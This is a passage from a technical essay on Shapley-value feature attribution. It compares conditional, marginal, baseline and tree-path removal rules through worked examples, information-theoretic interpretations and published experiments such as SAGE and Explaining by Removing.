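Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick proposed in 2016, uses product-of-marginals removal. It differs from marginal removal when two or more features are missing. To remove an applicant's age and years of employment, marginal removal replaces both values with those of one past applicant, while product-of-marginals removal takes them from different applicants and so may combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment.

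In the running example, the two rules differ only when no features are known, and product-of-marginals removal then gives 0.45, the value consistent with the others. Product-of-marginals removal is consistent in general. If $q(X)$ makes all the features independent, learning some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so averaging over the rest without regard to the known values is the same as conditional removal under $q(X)$. Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme case, in which two binary features are always equal, each value is equally common, and the model multiplies them. With no features known, marginal removal gives 0.5 and product-of-marginals removal gives 0.25.

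*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) groups KernelSHAP and Quantitative Input Influence together as interventional methods that work in slightly different ways. That difference determines which of them passes the test.

Uniform removal also treats the features as independent, but it draws each one evenly from its range instead of using the frequencies in the data. Covert and colleagues attribute this rule to IME, a 2010 method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They note that the description of IME is ambiguous and that Lundberg and Lee interpreted the method as drawing values from the training data.

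A removal method can pass the test even if its distribution is unrealistic. Suppose most loan applicants earn less than \$100,000 but one earns \$10 million. Uniform removal would replace missing incomes with values averaging about \$5 million. The resulting values would all fit one joint distribution, but it would describe a population unlike any the lender has seen.

### Baseline removal passes only as a limit

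Covert and colleagues say that baseline removal is consistent with a distribution that puts all its mass on the baseline. This is true under their definition, but the definition requires very little in this case.

With the baseline $(0,0)$, the running example gives $F$(none) = 0.1. This is the model's lowest output, and an average can equal the lowest value only if all the weight is on it, so $q(X)$ must put all its probability on $(0,0)$. Under this distribution, $X_1 = 1$ never happens, so consistency places no limit on $F(x_1 = 1)$. Baseline removal sets it to 0.5, but 0.99 would pass too. For the input $(1,1)$, the definition restricts only $F$(none).

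Sundararajan and Najmi offer a better justification. They let each feature independently take its actual value with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and its baseline value otherwise. Every coalition's known values then have a positive probability, and conditional removal is well defined. In the running example, it gives

$$F(x_1 = 1) = (1 - \varepsilon) \times 0.5 + \varepsilon \times 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4\varepsilon.$$

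If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.504, while $F(x_2 = 1)$ is 0.306 and $F$(none) is about 0.106. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the three values approach the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of baseline removal. They are consistent for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, though slightly different from those of baseline removal. They match baseline removal at $\varepsilon = 0$, but most of the conditional probabilities are then undefined.

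Sundararajan and Najmi tailor this distribution to one input at a time. A single distribution can cover all inputs if we spread the small probability over all the values each feature can take.

This makes baseline removal a legitimate limit of consistent rules, but the distribution is a strange choice for explaining a real case. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the input $(1,1)$ has a probability of 0.0001, compared with 0.4 in the data.

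### The tree-path rule

The tree-path rule applies to decision trees and to models that combine many of them. Lundberg and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as part of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for calculating Shapley values quickly, and presented it as a way to estimate conditional expectations. It uses only the tree and a count of the training examples that passed through each node. To find $F(x_S)$, it works down from the root:

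1. If a node splits on a known feature, follow the branch that the input takes.
2. If a node splits on a removed feature, follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training examples.
3. At a leaf, return the leaf's value.

For a model with many trees, it does this for each tree and combines the results as the model does. The rule needs no separate background data, and TreeSHAP calculates the Shapley values without going through the coalitions one by one. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

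Suppose that the running example's model is a tree that splits on $X_1$ at the root and then on $X_2$, and that it had 100 training examples in the same proportions as the data. To calculate $F(x_1 = 1)$, the rule follows the branch for $X_1 = 1$, which received 50 examples. Ten of these went on to $X_2 = 0$ and 40 to $X_2 = 1$, so the result is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82.$$

This is the conditional value. To calculate $F(x_2 = 1)$, the rule starts at the root without knowing $X_1$. Half the training examples took each branch, so it gives the branches equal weight and then follows $X_2 = 1$ in both:

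$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.60.$$

This is the marginal value. The conditional value is 0.78, because 40 of the 50 examples with $X_2 = 1$ also have $X_1 = 1$. The rule does not account for this because it sets the weights at the root before it uses the information about $X_2$.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows the error with a similar tree and six data points. Three points have $X_2 = 0$, and two of those have $X_1 = 0$, so the correct weights are 2/3 and 1/3, but the algorithm uses 1/2 for both. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) describes the rule's hidden assumption as a Markov property along the tree's path, which means that, given the path to a split, the other known features must not help predict which branch comes next.

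No distribution fits the rule's values in the running example. The values for $X_1$ require $X_2 = 1$ to have probability 0.8 when $X_1 = 1$ and 0.2 when $X_1 = 0$, so the features must be dependent. The values for $X_2$ require $X_1$ to be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $X_2$ is, so the features must be independent. Allowing some feature values to have probability zero doesn't help either, since $F$(none) would again have to equal one of the other four values.

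Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg which feature distribution the algorithm assumed, and Lundberg answered "the distribution generated by the tree". But the counts in this tree reproduce $p(X)$ exactly, and under $p(X)$ the value for $X_2 = 1$ is 0.78, not 0.60.

Each value of the tree-path rule is an average of the model's outputs, with weights that add up to 1. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* studies how attributions change when the training data change slightly. Its results require only that the values be such averages, so they apply to the tree-path rule as well as to marginal and conditional removal. Consistency also requires the weights for all coalitions to come from the same distribution.

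The rule also depends on how the tree is arranged. A tree that splits on $X_2$ first can represent the same model, but the attributions change from 0.32 and 0.10 to 0.17 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a more realistic example in which two trees compute the same function but the rule ranks their features in opposite orders for at least 27% of the data points. The two trees score almost equally on the usual training criteria, so chance could determine which one a developer gets. Conditional and marginal removal avoid this problem because they use only the model's outputs and the data.

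Papers disagree about what the tree-path rule approximates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* classes it as conditional, as Lundberg and colleagues intended. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, evaluate it as an estimate of the marginal values and prove that it can miss them even with unlimited data. In the running example, it gives the correct conditional values only for $X_1$ and the correct marginal values only for $X_2$, so it is wrong on either reading. If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal values are the same, and the rule converges to them as the training data grow.

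Despite these problems, the popular tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM still use the path-based version of TreeSHAP, according to Liu and colleagues. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a method for computing Shapley values faster, covers the same value function.

### Some distribution or the data distribution?

These results separate two requirements. The weaker one is that a rule be consistent with *some* distribution. It excludes the tree-path rule, and it excludes marginal removal unless the features are independent or the particular model makes it consistent. It admits conditional, product-of-marginals and uniform removal, baseline removal in the limit, and a further rule for every other distribution. The stronger requirement is consistency with $p(X)$, and when the features are dependent, only conditional removal meets it for every model.

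Someone who prefers interventional attributions but accepts the weaker requirement could switch from marginal to product-of-marginals removal instead of adopting conditional removal. In the running example, this would change the attributions only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.275 and from 0.16 to 0.175. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that features the model never uses still get zero attribution under any distribution with independent features, so the switch would keep one of the main attractions of interventional attributions.

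It would have drawbacks, however. Under marginal removal, $F$(none), the baseline for attributions, is the model's average output on real cases. Under product-of-marginals removal it is 0.45, the average for a population that does not exist. The rule would also give the model more unrealistic inputs, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

Consistency therefore justifies conditional removal only if we also assume that $q(X)$ should be $p(X)$. The best reason to assume this is accuracy. If the model's probabilities are correct, 82% of real cases with $X_1 = 1$ have the outcome $Y = 1$. A forecaster who knew only that $X_1 = 1$ and used the product-of-marginals value of 0.70 would be coherent, but would underestimate the frequency of $Y = 1$ by 12 percentage points. This is a strong reason to choose $p(X)$ if $F(x_1 = 1)$ is meant to describe real cases, but it doesn't apply under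 the interventional reading.

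## What does a consistent value function tell us that others do not?

The argument from accuracy goes further if the model is *optimal*, which means that $f(x)$ is the true probability of $Y = 1$ for every input. Conditional removal then averages true probabilities with the true weights, and the tower property gives

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, p(Y = 1 \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S \bigr] = p(Y = 1 \mid X_S = x_S).$$

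Each value is the best possible forecast from the known features alone. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that only conditional removal turns an optimal model into an optimal forecast for every coalition. Their paper introduced SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance on a whole dataset among its features. They also showed that, with conditional removal and an optimal model, this performance is a quantity of information.

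### From prediction errors to information

The link comes from *log loss*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whichever outcome occurs, and a forecast that assigned the actual outcome a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits. Cross-entropy is the average of this loss, usually with natural logarithms.

Write $F_y(x_S)$ for the probability that the subset function gives to outcome $y$, and let a coalition's value be the loss it saves compared with knowing nothing. For a single case, this is

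$$v(S) = \log_2 F_y(x_S) - \log_2 F_y(\varnothing) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)},$$

which information theorists call *pointwise mutual information*. Suppose the input $(1,1)$ in the running example turns out to have $Y = 1$. Learning that $X_1 = 1$ raised the probability of this outcome from 0.48 to 0.82, which is worth 0.77 bits. If the outcome is $Y = 0$ instead, the same fact lowered its probability from 0.52 to 0.18, and the value is −1.53 bits because the evidence pointed the wrong way.

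For a dataset, we average over cases:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 F_Y(\varnothing)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 F_Y(X_S)\bigr].$$

With no features known, $F_Y(\varnothing)$ is $p(Y)$, so the first term is the entropy $H(Y)$, which measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows only the base rate. In the second term, $F_Y(X_S)$ is $p(Y \mid X_S)$, so the term is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the average uncertainty that remains once the features in $S$ are known. The difference is the *mutual information* between the outcome and those features:

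$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S).$$

The Shapley formula uses the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins a coalition. The entropy $H(Y)$ cancels out of this difference, which leaves

$$H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i).$$

This is the *conditional mutual information* $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information feature $i$ adds about $Y$ for someone who already knows $X_S$. It is never negative, so no feature can receive a negative attribution.

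A similar result holds for regression with squared error, where $v(S)$ is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$, or the part of the outcome's variance that the known features explain. Covert and colleagues recommend leaving it as a variance, since converting it to information requires normally distributed outcomes.

### The running example in bits

We assume the running example's model is optimal. The outcome is almost evenly split, so $H(Y)$ is 0.999 bits. Knowing $X_1$ gives a forecast of 0.82 half the time and 0.14 the other half. These forecasts leave 0.680 and 0.584 bits of uncertainty, respectively. The average is 0.632 bits, so $X_1$ provides about 0.367 bits of information about $Y$.

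The same loss calculation with marginal removal uses forecasts of 0.70 and 0.20 and gives about 0.331 bits.

| | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $X_1$ alone | 0.367 | 0.331 |
| Value of $X_2$ alone | 0.279 | 0.199 |
| Value of both | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Shapley value of $X_1$ | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| Shapley value of $X_2$ | 0.174 | 0.152 |

The gap between 0.367 and 0.331 is the cost of a poorer forecast. The extra log loss from predicting $r$ when the true distribution is $p$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

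$$D(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{r(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between the correct prediction and marginal removal's prediction is 0.055 bits when $X_1 = 1$, where marginal removal predicts 0.70 instead of 0.82, and 0.018 bits when $X_1 = 0$, where it predicts 0.20 instead of 0.14. The marginal figure therefore equals the information in $X_1$ minus an average penalty of 0.036 bits for these inaccurate predictions.

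This penalty also distorts how much the full model appears to lose when a feature is removed. Removing $X_2$ loses 0.069 bits under conditional removal but 0.105 under marginal removal. In the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues argue for staying as close to the original model as possible because other rules can exaggerate this loss.

Baseline removal can produce much larger errors. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the forecast with no features known is 0.1, although 48% of cases have $Y = 1$. Learning $X_1$ then appears to save 0.876 bits, about twice the information in both features together. Most of the saving comes from correcting a bad starting forecast.

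Product-of-marginals removal also gives mutual information if we draw the cases from the product of marginals, and $X_1$ then carries 0.191 bits. But a lender deciding whether to pay for credit reports needs to know how much information they provide about its actual applicants, and only $q(X) = p(X)$ gives that figure.

### When the model is wrong

Real models are not optimal, and Covert and colleagues present the information quantities as targets that explanations approximate. The approximation can be poor. Suppose again that the true probability at $(1,1)$ is 0.6, while the model still outputs 0.9. $X_1$ then carries 0.160 bits about $Y$, but the loss calculation with conditional removal gives 0.090. Adding $X_2$ reduces the value to 0.041, because the model is overconfident when given both features. The Shapley value of $X_2$ is −0.002, even though $X_2$ alone carries about 0.1 bits.

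These figures still correctly describe the model's performance, and they can help locate a fault. In the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a test set of bank marketing data without retraining the model. The month's importance fell well below its level in the uncorrupted data, which showed where the problem was.

Some information quantities hold for any model. Imagine drawing an artificial outcome $Z$ from the model's own probabilities, so that $Z = 1$ with probability $f(X)$. The model is optimal for predicting $Z$ by construction, so the derivation above goes through with $Z$ in place of $Y$:

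$$v(S) = I(Z; X_S).$$

For the faulty model, this value is still 0.367 bits for $X_1$, because it measures what $X_1$ reveals about the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The following table shows which interpretations depend on the model being correct. All the interpretations in the table assume conditional removal, and those based on loss hold to within a constant.

| What $v(S)$ tracks | What it measures | Needs an optimal model? |
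|---|---|---|
| Output for one input | Probability of $Y$ given $x_S$ | Yes |
| Log loss for one case | Pointwise mutual information between $x_S$ and the outcome | Yes |
| Expected log loss for one input | How close the forecast from $x_S$ is to the forecast from all of $x$ | Yes |
| Log loss over a dataset | Mutual information between $X_S$ and $Y$ | Yes |
| Loss against the model's own output for one input | How close the output from $x_S$ is to the full output | No |
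| Loss against the model's own output over a dataset | Mutual information between $X_S$ and $Z$ | No |

Another argument for conditional removal also works for any model. Suppose we approximate $f(X)$ with a forecast $g(X_S)$ that uses only the known features, and let $F(X_S)$ be the forecast that conditional removal gives. In the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues split the average divergence between $f(X)$ and $g(X_S)$ into a part that doesn't depend on $g$ and the average divergence between $F(X_S)$ and $g(X_S)$. The second part is zero only if $g$ equals $F$, so conditional removal gives the closest such approximation to the model. The same holds for squared error.

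The meaning of $F(x_S)$ is disputed, but someone who doesn't accept that it is a probability of $Y$ would arrive at the same formula if they wanted a substitute that stays as close as possible to the model's outputs on real cases. They could still reject that goal, as defenders of interventional attributions do.

Covert and colleagues also look for support in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1982 that people who imagine how a bad event could have gone differently tend to undo its surprising parts. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to likely alternatives. This might make its results feel natural to users, but the finding describes how people tend to reason, which is weak evidence that they should calculate attributions this way.

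### The census experiment

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of removal rule, target and summary formula on three datasets. On the first, a census dataset with 12 features, they trained a tree-based model to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They combined six ways of removing features with five ways of summarizing the results, and applied the 30 resulting methods to 256 people.

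With only 12 features, they could train a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets. They used the resulting explanations as the standard because an optimal model trained on $X_S$ alone outputs $p(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$, which is also what conditional removal gives for an optimal full model. To approximate conditional removal, they also trained a *surrogate model*, one additional model that learns to reproduce $f$'s output when some features are hidden.

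The surrogate's explanations were closest to the standard on average, by both correlation and squared error, although they occasionally had large errors. Baseline and uniform removal usually gave very different explanations. Marginal and product-of-marginals removal sometimes came close to the surrogate but were usually less similar to the standard.

This shows that a surrogate can approximate conditional values well, but not that conditional values are the right target, because the standard already assumes they are. The experiment also suggests that the choice of value function sometimes matters little, since marginal and product-of-marginals removal gave almost identical explanations. Covert and colleagues attribute this either to weak dependence between the features or to a model that doesn't capture that dependence.

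### The MNIST experiment and circular tests

The second dataset was MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits. Covert and colleagues used 25 methods to explain the loss of a neural network that recognizes the digits. In one image of a 4, the blank area at the top is important because it distinguishes the 4 from a 9. The surrogate gave this area credit, but baseline removal that sets pixels to zero always gives it none, because removing a blank pixel changes nothing.

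They then scored the methods on 100 digits with two common tests. The *deletion* test removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest first and measures the network's average loss as pixels are removed. A good ranking should make the loss rise quickly, so higher scores are better. Their version of the *insertion* test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so lower scores are better.

Both tests need their own way of removing pixels, and Covert and colleagues tried three. They set pixels to zero, used the surrogate, or used a new classifier that they had trained on incomplete images. These are the deletion scores for explanations based on Shapley values:

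| Removal rule in the explanation | Test removes pixels with zeros | Test uses the surrogate | Test uses the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zeros) | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Uniform | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Product-of-marginals | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Marginal | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

Baseline removal ranked first and the surrogate last when the test used zeros, but they swapped places when the test used the surrogate. The insertion scores changed similarly, although marginal removal (0.125) slightly beat baseline removal (0.134) when the test used zeros.

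A deletion score depends on a value function, just as an attribution does. An explanation ranks features by how much their removal changes the output under its own removal rule. If the deletion test uses the same rule, it checks the ranking against the numbers that produced it.

Such a test can establish little because its result depends on the value function used to remove features. In the running example, the tree-path rule that splits on $X_2$ first ranks $X_2$ above $X_1$ for the input $(1,1)$. Under that rule's values, removing $X_2$ lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.70, while removing $X_1$ lowers it only to 0.78, so a deletion test using the same rule would support this ranking. Under the conditional values, removing $X_1$ lowers the output to 0.78 and removing $X_2$ only to 0.82, so the test would support the opposite ranking. The tree-path rule can therefore do well on a test that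 uses its own values, even though no distribution fits them.

The surrogate also ranked first under the new classifier, which none of the explanations used. But this test may not be neutral, because if training succeeds, the new classifier also estimates the probability of each digit given the visible pixels, which is what conditional removal gives for an optimal model. The ranking is evidence that the surrogate finds informative pixels. As Covert and colleagues acknowledge, it is weaker evidence about whether an explanation is faithful to the original network.

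The summary formula also made a large difference. With the surrogate and the new classifier's test, Shapley values scored 3.728, but measuring the effect of removing one pixel at a time scored 0.300, the worst result for any rule with that formula. Neighbouring pixels contain most of the information in a missing pixel, so removing just one hardly changes a conditional value. A method that measures only these small changes therefore gains little from consistent values.

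Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, report a similar problem with tests that remove pixels, which give conflicting rankings of attribution methods. They trace much of the conflict to the shape of the removed region, which can reveal what was in the image even when the pixel values are gone. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces this leakage and makes the tests agree more often. Agreement is useful, but tests can agree because they share an assumption about how to remove features.

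### The breast cancer experiment

The third dataset recorded gene activity in the tumours of 510 breast cancer patients, and the task was to predict each tumour's molecular subtype. To limit overfitting, Covert and colleagues drew ten random sets of 100 genes from the 17,814 available and kept the set that gave the best predictions. They then explained the loss of a logistic regression model over the whole dataset.

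To score each method, they trained new models on its top gene, its top two genes and so on up to twenty, and averaged the losses. The surrogate with Shapley values, which is roughly SAGE, did best overall. The surrogate also generally did better than other removal rules with other summary formulas. Most methods ranked ESR1, which has a known link to breast cancer, as the most important gene.

This test is less circular than deletion because it never removes features from the model being explained. It evaluates which genes are most useful for predicting the subtype, which is what a researcher choosing genes to measure would want to know. For that purpose, the result favours conditional removal, though it comes from one small dataset. The result doesn't show which genes the original model relied on.

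An earlier experiment in the SAGE paper supports the Shapley summary but cannot support conditional removal. Covert and colleagues computed the SAGE values with marginal removal because sampling from the conditional distribution was too difficult. For each of five datasets, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked how well a subset's total importance predicted the retrained model's performance. SAGE was best on three datasets and close to the best on the other two.

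### Importance as a property of the population

Recent statistical work treats conditional importance as having a true population value that analysts can estimate from data. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the value of a coalition as the reduction in prediction error that the best possible model could achieve with those features. They note that, for squared error, SAGE with conditional removal converges to the Shapley values of this quantity if the fitted model converges to the optimal one.

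Their simulations show why this condition matters. They generated data with known feature importances and tried to recover them with several kinds of model. When the outcome depended only on interactions between features, the best models identified the important features with average F1 scores of about 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The elastic net, a linear method that cannot represent interactions, scored 0.362. All these models used the same conditional value function, so the difference in scores came from the models.

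They also give an example that separates several meanings of importance. The outcome is the product of two independent standard normal features, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a third feature $Q$ has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$. Knowing only one of the three features doesn't help predict the average outcome. If the other two are known, $W$ adds 1 unit of explained variance, $Z$ adds $1 - \rho^2$ and $Q$ adds nothing. But $Q$ helps someone who knows $W$ and not $Z$, so its Shapley value is $\rho^2/6$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the Shapley values are 0.635 for $W$, 0.230 for $Z$ and 0.135 for $Q$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say the credit to $Q$ is not an error. That is true if importance means information, but the optimal model never uses $Q$.

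Estimates of these quantities also need margins of error. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) covers only the marginal version and leaves confidence intervals for the conditional one to future work. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, provides conditional intervals for a dataset-wide measure of how much each feature reveals about the model's output. The model doesn't have to be optimal, because the target is its output. In simulations with 500 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. However, the features were independent, so conditional and marginal removal had the same true values, and the simulations did not test the intervals under the dependence that makes conditional removal difficult. Gnasso regards the two versions as answers to different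 questions and does not claim that either is always preferable.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) reach a similar view in *Null importance* by asking what it means for a feature to have no importance. It could mean that the feature carries no information about the outcome by itself, or that it adds none once all the other features are known. In the running example, $X_2$ carries 0.279 bits by the first measure and 0.069 by the second, and its Shapley value of 0.174 is their average. It could also mean that the model's output never changes with the feature, or that intervening on the feature would not affect the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods share the same definition of zero importance. The MNIST comparison fails this condition because a blank pixel has zero importance by construction under baseline removal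 but can be highly informative under conditional removal.

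## What is the case for interventional attributions?

A feature can carry a lot of information about an outcome even if the program never reads it. Janzing and colleagues are interested in what the program does with its inputs, so they want a value function that ignores such features. They ask what the program would output if someone set some of its inputs, and show that marginal removal computes this exactly.

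### Setting a program's inputs

The argument for interventional attributions distinguishes a true feature of the object, such as an applicant's income, from the number in the program's income field. The two normally match because the applicant's income determines the number, but a clerk could type in a different number. This would change the program's output without changing the applicant's income, age or credit history.

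Let $\tilde X_j$ be the true feature and $X_j$ the input. In normal use, $X_j = \tilde X_j$ for every feature, and the program computes $Y = f(X)$, where $Y$ now stands for the program's output, not the real outcome. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do-operator* to describe interventions. The expression $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$, overriding whatever would normally determine them. The effect on the output follows in three steps:

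1. The inputs in $S$ no longer copy the true features. They equal $x_S$.
2. The other inputs still copy their true features, so the output is $f(x_S, \tilde X_{\bar S})$.
3. Typing numbers into a program does not change the object they describe, so $\tilde X_{\bar S}$ keeps its usual joint distribution.

Averaging over that distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

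which is marginal removal. In the running example, *observing* that $X_1 = 1$ raises the probability that $X_2 = 1$ from 0.5 to 0.8, and the average output is 0.82. *Setting* the first input to 1 tells us nothing about $X_2$, so its probability stays at 0.5 and the average output is 0.70.

The intervention does not act on the removed inputs, so they also keep their dependence on one another. Product-of-marginals removal would restore consistency, but it describes a different experiment, one that also shuffles each removed input separately. Supporters of interventional attributions therefore have a reason not to switch to it.

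The derivation needs only one piece of causal knowledge, that the inputs determine the output, so an analyst can use it without knowing whether income affects credit history. For the same reason, the result describes the program and not the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ice cream sales and drownings. Entering higher sales into a model can raise the number of drownings it predicts, but selling ice cream does not cause drownings. The paper proves that changing a feature affects an accurate model's average output exactly when that feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. The proof holds only under strict conditions, including that there are no unobserved variables and that no feature is a consequence of the outcome.

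### A feature the program never reads

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are binary, each value is equally common, and the second feature always equals the first. For the input $(1,1)$, the two rules give the following results.

| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
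|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Conditional removal gives half the credit to $X_2$, a feature that the program never reads. This makes sense if credit reflects information about the output, since anyone who learns that $X_2 = 1$ also learns that the output is 1. But changing $X_2$ would never change the output, so it is strange to call it partly responsible.

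Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear models with two features. Suppose that $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, and that the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If each feature's expected value is a linear function of the other, conditional removal gives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}\Bigr) + \frac{\rho\beta_2 x_1}{2}.$$

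When $\beta_1 = 0$, the model's output does not depend on the first feature, but $\phi_1$ is still $\rho\beta_2 x_1 / 2$. Marginal removal instead gives $\beta_1 x_1$, which is zero.

### Why Shapley's axioms do not prevent this

The *dummy property* requires zero attribution for any feature the model never uses. Shapley's null-player axiom does not guarantee this, because the axiom applies to $v$, which depends on the data distribution as well as on $f$. In the example above, adding the second feature to the empty coalition raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1 under conditional removal, so the feature is not a null player.

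Sundararajan and Najmi show how large the effect can be. Their example has three possible inputs, one of which has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$.

| Probability | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f_1 = x_2^2$ | $f_2 = x_1$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The average of $f_1$ is about 2.5. For the input $(5,5)$, either feature identifies the whole input, so $v$ rises to 25 once one of them is known. Each feature receives 11.25, although $f_1$ does not use $x_1$. The same thing happened in a linear model that they trained to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional removal also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature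 it was supposed to ignore.

They also report a failure of linearity. If we explain $f_1$ as a function of $x_2$ alone, $x_2$ receives 22.5, and it receives nothing from $f_2$, which does not use it. But if we explain $f_1 + f_2$ as a function of both features, $x_2$ receives only 13.25.

This second failure occurs only because the list of features changes between the calculations. If we explain all three functions using both features, $x_2$ receives 11.25 from $f_1$ and 2 from $f_2$, which add up to 13.25. The conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, so linearity cannot fail while the list stays the same. The example is another case of the dummy problem, because adding an unused feature to the list can halve the attribution of a feature the model does use.

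In a third example, conditional removal reverses the apparent direction of an effect. Let $f(x) = 100x_1 + x_2$, and let the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ be equally likely. Raising $x_2$ always raises the output, but conditional removal gives $x_2$ an attribution of 16.1 at $(1,0)$ and −7.9 at $(1,1)$, so the lower value of $x_2$ gets the higher attribution. This happens because the input $(0,0)$ never occurs, so $x_2 = 0$ implies $x_1 = 1$, which adds 100 to the output. Marginal removal gives $x_2$ attributions of −0.67 and 0.33 at the same two inputs, so the higher value gets the higher attribution.

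Marginal removal does not make every axiom hold for $f$ either. If $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and both features equal 2, they can receive different attributions if their averages differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry and prefer baseline removal, which has its own uniqueness theorem. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average should get more credit for moving the output away from its average. Their reply is reasonable, but it shows that they too judge the axioms by what they want an attribution to measure.

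Covert and colleagues acknowledge that conditional removal may make features appear important even if the model does not use them. They also see an advantage in this, because it can reveal hidden influences. For example, a model that does not take an applicant's sex as input may still use features closely related to it.

### Are interventional values incoherent?

In the running example, no joint distribution has the values of marginal removal as its conditional probabilities. But if these values come from interventions, each one describes a separate experiment on the program, with its own distribution over the inputs. Let $Z$ again be an artificial outcome that equals 1 with probability $f(X)$.

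| Intervention | $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | Probability that $Z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Set $X_1 = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Set $X_1 = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Set $X_2 = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Set $X_2 = 0$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each row is an ordinary probability distribution. The probabilities of the four inputs add up to 1, and the last column is the model's average output under those probabilities. Nothing within a row violates countable additivity or the definition of conditional probability.

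The conflict appears only when we combine rows. The values 0.70 and 0.20 come from different experiments than the first row. If they were conditional probabilities from that row, their average of 0.45 would have to equal 0.48, because $X_1$ equals 1 half the time. Instead, 0.45 is the result of yet another experiment, in which a coin toss sets $X_1$. This breaks the link between the two inputs, so there is no reason to expect the same result as in normal use.

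Medical trials work the same way. If doctors usually give a drug to their sickest patients, the overall recovery rate in ordinary practice can differ from the rate in a trial that gives the drug to the same proportion of patients at random. This difference does not violate the laws of probability.

The five rows are compatible because they all follow from one causal model, with the same $f$, the same $p(X)$ and the same account of what an intervention changes. They are not conditional probabilities from one joint distribution, and Janzing and colleagues do not present them that way. The charge of inconsistency therefore depends on reading $F(x_S)$ as a prediction from partial information, as Covert and colleagues do.

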